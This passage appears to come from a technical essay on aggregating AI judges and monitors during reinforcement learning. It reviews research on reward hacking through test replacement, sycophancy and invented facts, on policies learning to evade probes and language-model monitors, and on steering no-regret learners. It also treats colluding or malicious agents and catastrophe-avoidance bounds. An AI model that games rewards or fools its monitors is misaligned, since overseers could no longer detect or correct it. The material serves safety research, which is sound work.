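The right rule depends on which scores are wrong, and we can't tell that from the scores alone. If the flawed responses are really worth 0.4, both judges overrate the mixture by 0.3 on average, and the minimum rule is the safe choice. If those responses are worth 1.0 and one judge was too harsh each time, the minimum rule loses 0.4 of quality.

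When the judges represent groups of people, both scores can be right. One group may like type 1 and the other type 2, and giving each its favourite half the time could be a reasonable compromise. Chakraborty and colleagues designed max-min training on averages for this purpose, and it suits it well. It is riskier when the judges are fallible measures of the same quality, because the policy can exploit judge 1's errors on some prompts and judge 2's on others and still get a high average score from both. The average of the per-response minimums never exceeds the lowest average score, so it is the more cautious estimate.

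Max-min training fails, as the minimum rule does, when both judges overrate the same response. If a fourth response has a true quality of 0.2 but both judges score it at 0.9, the max-min value rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The regret guarantee then pushes the policy toward that response. If the two average regrets add up to 0.056, the final mixture's average score must be at least 0.844 from each judge, which is possible only if the mixture produces the overrated response at least 72% of the time.

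### Opponents outside the panel

One remedy is to let the weights' side choose from more than the existing judges. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start with one imperfect reward and a reference policy. They then train against the worst of all possible rewards that have a correlation of r with the imperfect one on the reference policy's behaviour. In units of standard deviations, the policy's true improvement over the reference policy is at least

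r m − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²)

where m is the rise in the imperfect reward and χ² measures how far the policy's behaviour has moved from the reference. Suppose r is 0.4 and training has raised the imperfect reward by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.1, the policy has truly improved by at least 0.11. If χ² is 2, the formula allows it to have become worse by 0.52. The method therefore favours policies that gain a lot of reward without straying far.

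The guarantee holds only if the true reward belongs to the set, and it doesn't cover responses the reference policy never produces. The correlation r is unknown in practice, so Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. In their language model test, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the imperfect reward and one with 8 billion as the true reward. An ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly and had a lower worst-case return than their method. The difference in worst-case return is less impressive because their method optimises that measure.

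Another approach gives the adversary's role to the policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) formulates reward learning as a search for the reward model that is hardest to exploit, while the policy trained on that model looks for the largest exploit. In principle, the policy would find the response that both judges overrate. But the size of an exploit is the gap between the reward model and the truth, so every round needs fresh human feedback, and the game loses its main advantage of needing no labels.

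### When the goals are not opposite

Developers who have labels will usually want the weights to follow accuracy. The game is then no longer zero-sum, so the limit of v + ε_w on what a planning policy can gain no longer applies. Solving more problems may raise the policy's score and make the judges' work easier, while finding a flaw in a judge raises the score and makes the judges less accurate.

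In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) construct a game in which an opponent exploits a learner that uses exponential weights. The opponent chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

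(In the original, a small number that shrinks towards zero in longer games takes the place of 0.1.)

First suppose the opponent commits to a fixed mix of the two rows. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the opponent gets −2. If it plays Bottom exactly half the time, Right is a best response, and the opponent averages 0 there. If it plays Bottom less than half the time, it gets 0 when the learner chooses Left and a negative average payoff when the learner chooses Right. The most the opponent can earn per round by committing, which is the game's Stackelberg value, is therefore 0.

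The opponent now changes its behaviour halfway through 10,000 rounds. For simplicity, the learner always picks the column with the best total so far.

1. In rounds 1 to 5,000, the opponent plays Top. The learner settles on Left, and the opponent earns nothing. By the end, the columns' totals are 500 for Left, −5,000 for Middle and 0 for Right.
2. In rounds 5,001 to 5,500, the opponent plays Bottom. The learner stays with Left until its total has fallen to 0. The opponent still earns nothing.
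3. In rounds 5,501 to 10,000, the opponent keeps playing Bottom. Middle is now the learner's best choice in every round, but its total starts at −4,500 and catches up with Right's only at the very end. The learner therefore plays Right, and the opponent earns 2 per round, or 9,000 altogether.

When the actions' totals are close, exponential weights splits its probability between them, which reduces the opponent's payoff. With a standard learning rate for this game, the opponent earns about 7,850, or 0.79 per round. Deng and colleagues prove that in their version of the game, the opponent's average payoff approaches 1 per round as the game gets longer. The same plan works against Exp3 and any other algorithm that nearly always picks the action with the best record.

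The learner's external regret is only about 27, because no single column would have given it a total payoff above 0.

If the experts are judges, Middle is the judge that would catch the behaviour in the bottom row. The policy gives that judge a very poor record in the first half of training, then misbehaves while the developer still distrusts the judge.

### Swap regret

A stricter measure reveals the learner's mistake. Let φ be a replacement rule that assigns to each judge i a judge φ(i), which may be the same one. If the learner followed judge iₜ in round t, its swap regret is

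max over φ of Σₜ [ ℓ(iₜ, t) − ℓ(φ(iₜ), t) ]

where ℓ(i, t) is judge i's loss in round t. External regret allows only rules that replace every judge with the same one. Swap regret also allows rules such as "whenever you relied on judge 3, use judge 2 instead". In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have gained 1 in each of the last 4,500 rounds. The simple learner's swap regret is therefore 4,500, and that of exponential weights is about 4,000.

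Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's swap regret grows more slowly than T, an opponent can beat commitment by at most a vanishing amount per round. The proof sorts the rounds by the learner's action. Let V be the Stackelberg value, let S be the swap regret, and let the opponent's payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Let αⱼ be the mix of actions the opponent played in the rounds where the learner chose action j, and let δ be a small tolerance.

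- Suppose j was within δ of the learner's best response to αⱼ. Then the opponent earned about as much per round as it would have by committing to αⱼ. That is at most V + Cδ, where the constant C depends only on the game.
- Suppose j was worse than the best response by more than δ. Each of these rounds adds more than δ to the swap regret, so there are fewer than S/δ of them. In each, the opponent earned at most 2 more than V.

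Adding up all the rounds, the opponent's total is at most

VT + CδT + 2S/δ

Choosing δ = √(S/T) makes the excess over VT equal to (C + 2)√(ST). If S grows more slowly than T, the excess per round goes to zero.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build such a learner from ordinary exponential weights. It runs one copy of the algorithm for each judge. Copy i handles the rounds when the learner would rely on judge i, and its output is a set of weights over the judges to use instead. The learner chooses its own weights so that redistributing them according to the copies' outputs leaves them unchanged. It multiplies the losses it passes to copy i by judge i's weight. If every copy has low external regret, the learner has low swap regret. By the same proof as for exponential weights, swap regret is at most √(TN ln N / 2). For four judges and 10,000 rounds, that is 167, twice the bound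 on external regret.

This protection takes little extra effort for a developer who already has the true labels. It doesn't reduce the number of labels the learner needs or what the policy can gain by committing to a fixed behaviour. If the policy's best fixed behaviour is to flatter every judge consistently, it can still do so when the learner has low swap regret.

With only two judges, the developer doesn't need a separate algorithm to get low swap regret. There are three replacement rules to consider: always use judge 1, always use judge 2, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two rules, so low external regret implies low swap regret.

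### What an opponent has to know

The opponent in the example knows the learner's payoffs exactly. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that, without this knowledge, no strategy can reach the Stackelberg value against every low-regret learner. Two games that require different behaviour from the opponent can look the same to it, and some low-regret learners never act in a way that reveals which game is being played.

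The opponent can do better if it knows how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues show that if the learner uses stochastic mirror ascent with known settings, the opponent can estimate the learner's payoffs and then commit to its own best fixed behaviour. Stochastic mirror ascent includes a form of exponential weights. A developer who publishes the algorithm and its learning rate may therefore make the learner easier to steer.

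An opponent also needs time to learn how to exploit a learner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) describes games in which an opponent can learn the best strategy to commit to fairly quickly against any learner with low swap regret. Against some learners that favor the actions with the best record, such as exponential weights, the number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the number of actions. So the algorithm that an informed opponent can exploit most may be harder for an uninformed opponent to learn to exploit. Brown and colleagues also calculate the most that an opponent can extract from any learner with low external regret. It can extract that much in every game only from a specially designed learner, and in some games it provably extracts less from learners that favor the actions with the best record.

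### Would a policy in training do this?

Steering requires planning across rounds. In the example, Bottom gives the opponent at least as high a payoff as Top in every column, so an opponent that maximises its current payoff always plays Bottom. The learner soon settles on Middle, and the opponent gets close to −2 per round. To earn 0.79 instead, the opponent has to play the worse row for 5,000 rounds, losing about 960 against exponential weights before the plan yields any gain.

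Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the current score, so it gives a policy no reason to make that sacrifice. The papers on steering study small matrix games, not language models, and there seems to be no published case of a policy giving up score during training to shift its judges' weights. The risk would be greater if a training episode spanned several updates to the judges' weights, because the policy could then be rewarded later in the episode for giving up score earlier. Keeping the weights fixed within each episode would remove that incentive.

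Developers could also test directly whether a policy learns to steer the weights on its judges. They would train one copy of the policy with weights that adapt to it, record those weights, and then train a second copy on the recorded sequence, which doesn't react to the policy. If the first copy repeatedly accepted lower scores early on and earned higher ones later, while the second did not, the first probably learned to steer the weights.

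## Penalising a model when a monitor flags it

A policy can make a monitor less reliable without long-term planning. If the developer lowers the reward for flagged responses, training makes unflagged responses more likely, including bad ones that the monitor missed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) measures how much this weakens monitors and tests several ways to reduce the effect.

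### Three tasks with a loophole

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks. Each task allowed reward hacking through a loophole that let the model earn a high reward without doing the task properly.

| Task | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The policy can replace the function that runs the tests |
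| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Half of the patients suggest a wrong diagnosis, and the policy can go along with it |
| Biography writing | Scores for correctness, quality and detail, with detail counted twice | The policy can invent facts |

In this experiment, the policies found the loopholes during ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas earlier experiments had often prompted or fine-tuned a model to cheat before training began. Each version of the experiment had ten runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data. The policies answered without writing out their reasoning first.

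There were two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's activations. For the coding task, it was trained on examples of deception unrelated to the coding problems. The other was Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model, which graded each response using a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. Whenever the monitor flagged a coding response, the policy lost 3 points, as many as it earned for passing the tests.

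The baselines were the original model, a policy trained with the loophole closed, and a policy trained with the loophole open and no monitor. All ten unmonitored coding runs ended in cheating, and so did most of the monitored ones. The monitors also did little to protect the policy's real ability. When tested with the loophole closed, policies trained under the language-model monitor solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained under the probe solved slightly fewer. Policies trained with the loophole closed did much better.

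With both monitors, the policies learned to write responses that the monitor judged less accurately. The policy trained against the probe first cheated in ways that the probe had missed from the start. Once cheating was common, the policy's activations also shifted, so the probe scored a response lower than it would have scored the same text using the original model's activations. The probe caused this shift even though it affected training only through the reward.

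### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

Wong and colleagues also made artificial monitors by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the correct verdicts on responses. A policy cannot learn to exploit these errors, because nothing about a response predicts them.

On a test set of coding responses collected beforehand, the probe was right 76% of the time and the language-model monitor 86%. Yet the artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy each matched or beat them, both at preventing cheating and at improving the policy's real ability.

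Some arithmetic shows what a monitor has to achieve. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points, 3 for the tests and 0.5 for compiling. A monitor with 90% accuracy takes 3 points away nine times out of ten, which leaves an average of

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

A policy that tries to solve the problem gets 0.5 for compiling. It succeeds about 35% of the time at the stage when cheating usually takes off, and the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of its attempts. Its average reward is

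0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The model therefore gets more reward from trying than from cheating. The next table shows the same calculation for the other monitors, using the two real monitors' error rates on the test set.

| Monitor | Cheating responses flagged | Honest responses flagged | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
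| Artificial, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Language model | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

By these figures, cheating and trying get about the same reward under the language-model monitor, while cheating gets much more under the 70% monitor. The language-model monitor should therefore have been much better at preventing cheating, but it wasn't. Its error rates were measured on responses that no policy had written to evade it, and they stopped being accurate once a policy trained against it.

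If a monitor caught every kind of cheating except one, and that kind made up 10% of the cheating in the test set, it would catch 90% overall, like the better artificial monitor. But a policy that switched to the kind it misses would earn the full 3.5 points every time, whereas every kind of cheating would earn 0.8 on average if the monitor's errors were random.

Developers can make detection similarly unpredictable if they have a reliable way to check some of the responses. For example, they could run the original tests on a random fifth of the coding responses and penalise only the cheating they find there. At a 35% success rate, trying earns 1.55 points without a monitor, so the average penalty for cheating has to exceed 1.95 points, which means a penalty of about 10 points for each detected cheat. Such large, infrequent penalties might make training unstable, and Wong and colleagues did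 not test them. But the policy could not lower its chance of being checked by changing how it cheats.

### Evasion that carries over to other monitors

A policy that learns to evade one monitor can also become harder for others to catch. Wong and colleagues tested this on three of the runs monitored by Qwen3 235B, whose own accuracy fell by 43% during training. They gave the policies' responses to three language models that were not used in the training. Accuracy fell by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1, with 95% confidence intervals of 15 to 19 points either way.

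So most of the evasion carried over. The policy may have learned something that misleads language models in general, or the four monitors may have shared a weakness from the start. All four used the same instructions, which could have made their errors more alike. Wong and colleagues also suggest that stronger monitors or better instructions might reduce the effect.

This makes a regret bound much less useful. For illustration, suppose all four monitors start out 86% accurate and lose 43, 34, 33 and 30 percentage points:

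| | Wrong verdicts in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Any of the monitors at its original accuracy | 1,400 |
| Monitor used in training, after evasion | 5,700 |
| Best of the other three, after evasion | 4,400 |
| Exponential weights, after evasion (at most, in expectation) | 4,483 |

The guarantee for exponential weights holds here, since it makes at most 83 more errors than the best monitor. It would also make more than 1,200 fewer errors than the monitor that the policy had learned to evade. But the best monitor now makes 4,400 errors instead of 1,400, and the theorem does not limit that increase. A panel of the four would also have more shared error than before training.

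Even the 4,400 figure may be too optimistic, because external regret doesn't account for how the policy would react. Once the algorithm shifted weight to GLM 5.1, the policy would start training against GLM 5.1.

### How strong the penalty should be

In the arithmetic above, halving the penalty to 1.5 points makes cheating the better choice again even with the 90% monitor, at 2.15 points against 1.40 for trying. Doubling the original 3-point penalty to 6 gives −1.9 for cheating and 0.95 for trying. If monitors never got worse, developers could choose a large penalty.

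But a larger penalty also gives the policy more to gain from evading the monitor. Wong and colleagues measured the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps, before cheating had emerged. They varied this average by changing the size of the penalty, how easily the monitor flagged a response, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or rose with the monitor's score.

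Runs in which the penalty made up more of the reward ended in cheating or collapse less often (a correlation of −0.65). Weak penalties failed because the policy kept cheating despite an occasional penalty. With probes, however, the policy's activations also shifted more when the penalty made up more of the reward, though this correlation was weak (−0.24). At the strongest setting, with a doubled penalty that rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed and the policy gave only wrong answers.

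One run is particularly worrying because it looked like a success. The probe was set to flag responses very readily, and the policy never took up cheating. At the start, the probe flagged about 60% of responses, all of them wrongly. Over 400 steps, the policy's activations shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. Wong and colleagues found that the probe caught 89% of saved examples of cheating before the run and 48% afterwards. A developer who looked only at the responses would have seen an honest policy and a probe that had stopped raising false alarms. If the policy had started to cheat later, the probe would have missed about half of the cheating.

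### Dropping flagged responses

The developer can leave flagged responses out of the training update instead of penalising them. With a penalty, if two answers are equally wrong, the unflagged one gets the higher reward, so training favours whatever kept the monitor from flagging it. Dropping the flagged answer removes this comparison, which would otherwise teach the policy evasion.

Dropping the responses flagged by the probe prevented the shift in activations completely. The policy could still cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start, because those responses stayed in training and earned a high reward. With the language-model monitor, dropping responses was no better than penalising them.

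Even perfect labels did not make this method reliable. When Wong and colleagues dropped exactly the responses that the true labels marked as cheating, cheating still took over in four of ten runs. They counted a response as cheating only if it replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Responses that replaced the tests but still solved the problem therefore stayed in training and earned the full reward. By training on them, the policy learned to replace the tests, and nothing in the reward discouraged it from doing so when its solution was wrong. A monitor that flags too much can work better than perfect labels because it also removes these borderline cases.

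Dropping responses also reduces the amount of training data. If the monitor flags most of the answers to a prompt, few remain to compare, and the policy learns little from that prompt.

### Better monitors and easier problems

More capable language models worked better as monitors during training, although their accuracy beforehand did little to predict this. On the test set, GLM 5.1 was right 85.2% of the time and Qwen3 235B 85.7%. After training under GLM 5.1, policies solved 19.4% of problems with the loophole closed, compared with 12.7% under Qwen3 235B. Letting the monitor reason before its verdict made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate. The comparison included only four models, so the advantage of more capable monitors is plausible but not well established.

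A probe trained on the policy's own cheating also did better. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on responses from three unmonitored runs in which the policy had cheated, then repeated those runs with the probe as monitor. None of the repeated runs ended in cheating, and the policy's activations did not shift. In seven new runs with the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original probe. Repeating whole runs would probably take too much compute for a large model.

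Developers can also make the honest route more attractive. With a penalty of 3 points and a monitor whose errors are equally common in both directions, trying pays as well as cheating when the monitor's accuracy is 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems that the policy can solve. Wong and colleagues compared three sets of coding problems:

| Problems | Solved before training | Accuracy at which trying and cheating pay equally |
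|---|---|---|
| Hard (used in the other experiments) | 20% | 90% |
| Medium | 38% | 81% |
| Easy | 49% | 76% |

Without any monitor, cheating took over in all runs on the hard problems but only 60% of runs on the easy ones. Policies also cheated less often on easier problems when monitors were used. When cheating did take over, it took about 70 steps longer on the easy problems. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so easy problems seem to prevent some of the cheating rather than just delay it.

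### Results in medical chat and biography writing

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks. They lowered the threshold for flagging a response and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. For the monitor, they used either a more capable language model, with a penalty for flagged responses, or a probe, with flagged responses dropped.

In medical chat, the original probe did not reduce sycophancy. The modified probe reduced it by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level seen in training without the loophole, but the share of correct answers fell by 1.2 points. The improved language-model monitor reduced sycophancy by 23.2 points without making answers less accurate.

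Lowering the probe's threshold hardly changed its overall accuracy, which went from 62% to 61%. The probe caught 75% of sycophantic answers, up from 18%, but it also flagged 48% of acceptable answers, up from 10%. A developer who chose monitors by accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the lower threshold, which was the setting that worked.

Results for biographies were more uneven. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1.

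| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Loophole closed | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole open, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Original language-model monitor | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved language-model monitor | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved language-model monitor eliminated this kind of cheating, which unmonitored policies did in most of their biographies. Correctness rose well above the original model's but stayed below the level reached by training without the loophole. The improved probe made little difference. It had detected 68% of invented facts in its test data but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during training.

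All these results come from one small model, on tasks where the experimenters knew the loophole and could label every response. Developers often know neither the loophole nor the true labels. Larger policies may also find more sophisticated ways to evade a monitor. Wong and colleagues recommend that better monitoring supplement careful task design rather than replace it.

### Training against monitors or keeping them for detection

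Many safety researchers think developers should use some monitors only to detect bad behaviour, and never to train it away. The best-known evidence is a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses along with the main replies. Baker and colleagues penalised a model on coding tasks whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The model went on cheating but stopped making this obvious in its reasoning, so the developers lost a useful warning sign.

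Chains of thought are especially valuable for detecting misbehaviour because people can read them. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains OpenAI's policy against grading them during training. If developers reward reasoning for looking well-behaved, a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves.

Matt MacDermott uses a small calculation to show why a test is more useful if nobody trains on it, an argument that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also summarises. Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce a good model, meaning one with the intended goals. Suppose also that 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones pass a test. Out of 100 models, 9 good ones and 9 bad ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer instead trains every model to pass, and bad models can do so with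 only a slight change, all 100 pass and the chance stays at 10%.

One argument for training against monitors is that developers already train on imperfect measures of good behaviour, such as reward models. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, sees no fundamental reason to allow this for a model's responses but forbid it for its activations. A penalty should teach the model either honesty or concealment, depending on which is easier to learn. If the policy has a good honest alternative, the penalty should therefore lead to honesty as long as evading the monitor is harder than taking that alternative. The lower rate of cheating on easy coding problems fits this view.

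Josh Levy objects that the experiment by Baker and colleagues made concealment unusually easy. Their monitor read the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could keep its intentions out of its reasoning and still cheat in the code. With a monitor that read both, honest work might have been easier to learn than hiding the cheating in both. This is a fair objection to that experiment, but in the coding runs of Wong and colleagues, policies learned to evade a language-model monitor that read their entire response, including the code in which they cheated.

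Better monitors may make models more honest. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes experiments by the research organisation FAR, which used lie detectors to help label training data. In reinforcement learning with a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models ended up lying more than 85% of the time. When the detector caught more than about 80%, or a strong KL penalty kept the model close to an honest starting point, they lied less than 25% of the time. Using several different monitors at once may also help. Anthropic trained a model to get faulty code past monitors, and its reasoning helped it evade a monitor that checked only the code or only the reasoning. When both monitors were used, the model could no longer use its reasoning to evade them without revealing what it was doing.

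What the monitor penalises also matters. Kaufmann and colleagues, quoted in the same essay, classify rewards by whether the part for the reasoning conflicts with the part for the result. They found that only conflicting rewards made the reasoning less informative. A penalty for reasoning about cheating conflicts with the reward for the result whenever cheating increases that reward, so it is one of the riskier cases. Rewarding legible reasoning is probably safer, since a policy can usually write clearly without losing any reward for the result.

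When a policy learns to evade a probe, developers may be able to train a new one that works. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found evidence for this in three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. After the models were trained against repeatedly updated detectors, the experimenters fitted new probes from scratch. These probes ranked a random harmful example above a harmless one 85–90% of the time, and a dishonest example above an honest one 98–99% of the time, close to the figures before training.

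That result is better than Nanda expected. He had worried that repeatedly retraining a probe during training would make a model's activations hard to probe at all. But the new probes were trained and tested on the same kind of labelled examples. They might do worse on behaviour that a policy developed specifically to avoid detection, and a developer who doesn't know about that behaviour has no labelled examples of it.

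Both sides largely agree that developers need some monitor they haven't trained against. Critics of training on activations worry that if bad behaviour seems to disappear after such training, developers will have no reliable way to check whether it has. Nanda replies that developers can read a model's activations in many ways, and breaking one need not break the others. In the coding experiments, the shift in activations was largest at the layer the probe read, smaller at a nearby layer, and absent or in the opposite direction at three others. A probe at a distant layer might therefore still work after the first has failed, although it could miss the same cheating for other reasons.

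The language-model monitors give a reason not to assume this. In MacDermott's example, suppose the developer trains against one monitor and keeps another for the final test, but learning to evade the first also helps models evade the second, so 40% of bad models pass the final test instead of 10%. Then 9 good and 36 bad models pass, and a model that passes has only a 20% chance of being good. So developers need to measure how much a reserved monitor has weakened, for example by testing it during training on a random sample of responses with true labels. If they then adjust training until this monitor stops flagging responses, they are indirectly training against it as well.

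Keeping a monitor out of training is also difficult in practice. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that these models' reasoning had become less informative, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error had gone unnoticed in two earlier models.

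## When one approved mistake cannot be undone

A regret bound limits the sum of a learner's losses. Limiting the sum makes sense when mistakes do roughly equal harm and developers can correct them later. But a monitor that approves 9,999 harmless commands and one that wipes a company's backups has made only one mistake in 10,000, so its total loss can be low even though the damage is permanent.

### Wrong only where it matters

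In *Online guarantees and AI control* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers what developers can build on a system if they know only that it predicts well. Predicting well could mean that its total score on any sequence of questions is close to that of the best human strategy. But suppose the system can also predict some trivial detail that looks random to people. Each time it does, it gains a point over the human, which offsets a completely wrong answer to an important question. With enough trivial questions, it can get every important one wrong and still match people overall.

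Suppose 50 of 10,000 questions are important. A human loses 0.10 on every question, for a total of 1,000. The system loses 0.08 on each trivial question and 1 on each important one, for a total of 846. Its total loss is 154 lower than the human's, even though its answers to the important questions are all as wrong as possible.

Even without this extra skill, a regret bound allows such failures. In the earlier example with a bound of 83 over 10,000 rounds, the learner could spread its regret evenly or fail completely in the 83 rounds that matter most.

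Nothing in exponential weights concentrates its mistakes in important rounds, but it can still put most of the weight on the wrong judge. Suppose judge A makes 400 mistakes on ordinary responses and catches all 20 attempts at sabotage, while judge B makes 100 ordinary mistakes and misses all 20 attempts. At the learning rate of 0.033 from the earlier example, A ends up with about one 11,000th of B's weight. This is consistent with the theorem, because B made fewer mistakes overall, 120 to A's 400.

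Christiano thinks it would be very unnatural for a predictor to fail on purpose like this, so a good guarantee should exclude it. He proposes comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself, such as every strategy a person could carry out while consulting it. In the example, a person who used the system for trivial questions and their own judgement for important ones would lose 801, 45 less than the system alone. If the system had almost no regret against this person, it could not be failing on all the important questions.

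However, an allowance of 83 would still permit a gap of 45. The comparison also helps only if a person can recognise the important questions and answer them better. Christiano himself calls this "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least".

### Larger losses for worse mistakes

Developers could assign larger losses to worse mistakes, but the regret bound would grow with those losses. *Online learning 3: Adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, which presents an idea of Jessica Taylor's, considers catastrophes about 10²⁰ times as bad as an ordinary bad outcome. The regret bound for Exp3 would contain that factor.

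The proposed solution is to cap the losses that the algorithm learns from and check risky choices before they take effect. Let C be the probability that a choice causes a catastrophe, and let the choice's payoff be its ordinary reward minus a penalty of C/τ, where τ is a small number that sets how much risk is tolerable. The algorithm caps the penalty at z and checks the choice with probability C/(zτ), or always if that exceeds 1. With τ = 0.001 and z = 5, it checks a choice with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe a fifth of the time, and one with a 0.5% risk every time. A checked choice has no effect in the world, but the algorithm still learns its reward and its risk.

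Regret and the number of checks then both grow no faster than T^(5/6), however small τ is. The proof requires at least one option that never carries risk, which a self-driving car in traffic may not have. It also requires estimates of how often to check. These must never be too low, and their total can be too high by at most a constant factor. Most of the difficulty is in obtaining these estimates. If all the judges score a sabotage attempt as harmless, an estimate based on those scores will be too low, and the learner will probably not check the attempt.

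### When a regret bound is enough

Christiano's later essay *Low-stakes alignment* describes when average performance is a reasonable goal. Let ρ be the largest difference a single decision can make, and let k be the number of decisions an AI system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is for the system's total value to fall short of an aligned system's by at most O(ρk√T).

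Suppose a system makes a million decisions, so √T is 1,000, and the retraining delay is 1,000 decisions. If the worst decision can destroy a billionth of everything at stake, the formula limits the shortfall to 0.1% of everything at stake. If it can destroy a thousandth, the limit is 1,000 times everything at stake, which guarantees nothing. Developers can improve the guarantee by retraining sooner or by limiting the damage a single decision can do.

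Nobody has proven a bound of this kind for neural networks trained with standard methods, but Christiano argues informally that something similar should hold. He also warns that a system isn't safe just because each decision has low stakes. If people can't understand what the system is doing, the situation can get worse through many small steps, none of which looks alarming.

### Letting any agent object

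Christiano's *Delegating to a mixed crowd* deals with ten programs, each about as capable as a person. One or two of them probably want to help, and the others may be malicious. Each program starts with a budget of points, which it can spend on computing power. The scheme then works as follows:

1. A program proposes an action, claims that the human in charge would approve of it, and estimates what the human would pay for the work.
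2. Any other program can challenge the claim or the estimate. The two programs argue, and the human decides who is right.
3. If the challenge to the action succeeds, the action doesn't happen, and the program that proposed it has to compensate the challenger.
4. If no challenge succeeds, the action goes ahead and the program that proposed it earns points.

Exponential weights gives a judge with a poor record almost no influence, even in the one round where it alone is right. In Christiano's scheme, judge A could block all 20 sabotage attempts if it had enough points left to argue. It would lose many points if many of its 400 mistakes led to challenges it lost, so it would have to choose its challenges carefully.

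The scheme needs at least one program that recognises the danger and will report it. The human must also reach the right verdict in arguments that may be extremely frequent and complicated. Christiano suggests saving the human's time by having the programs bet on what the human would believe after a full hearing. The human then only has to examine claims on which the programs strongly disagree. He guesses that the scheme would work if and only if the arguments do. If an honest program notices a flaw in the rules, it can propose a correction just as it would propose any other action.

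Collusion becomes a serious concern if the programs only maximise points. Potential challengers might stay silent in return for a share of the points. The penalties are also a weak deterrent against a single irreversible act, and taking away points afterwards would not undo the harm. A malicious program could earn points honestly for thousands of rounds and then propose one action that no other program recognises as harmful.

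### When payoffs multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum of losses with a product. The payoff μ(t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through all T rounds is

μ(1) × μ(2) × … × μ(T)

An average loss of 0.0083 per round, or 83 over 10,000 rounds, now means a survival probability of about 10⁻³⁶. For a 99% chance of survival, the total loss can be at most about 0.01, or one millionth per round. A learner therefore needs its total regret to approach zero, whereas ordinary theory requires this only of its average regret.

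No learner can be sure of avoiding catastrophe by trial and error, because an untried action may be the catastrophic one. Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor, who shows the action they would take in the current case. The learner receives no other feedback, since in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. The learner's regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe, minus its own.

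The learner also has to apply the mentor's answers to new cases. Write x for the current case, x′ for an earlier one, m(x) for the mentor's action in case x, and μ(x, a) for the payoff of action a. The paper assumes that for some constant L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

This assumption, called local generalisation, means that copying the mentor's answer from a similar case is nearly as safe as asking again.

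Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalisation, the learner's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than T. This means that, in the worst case, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

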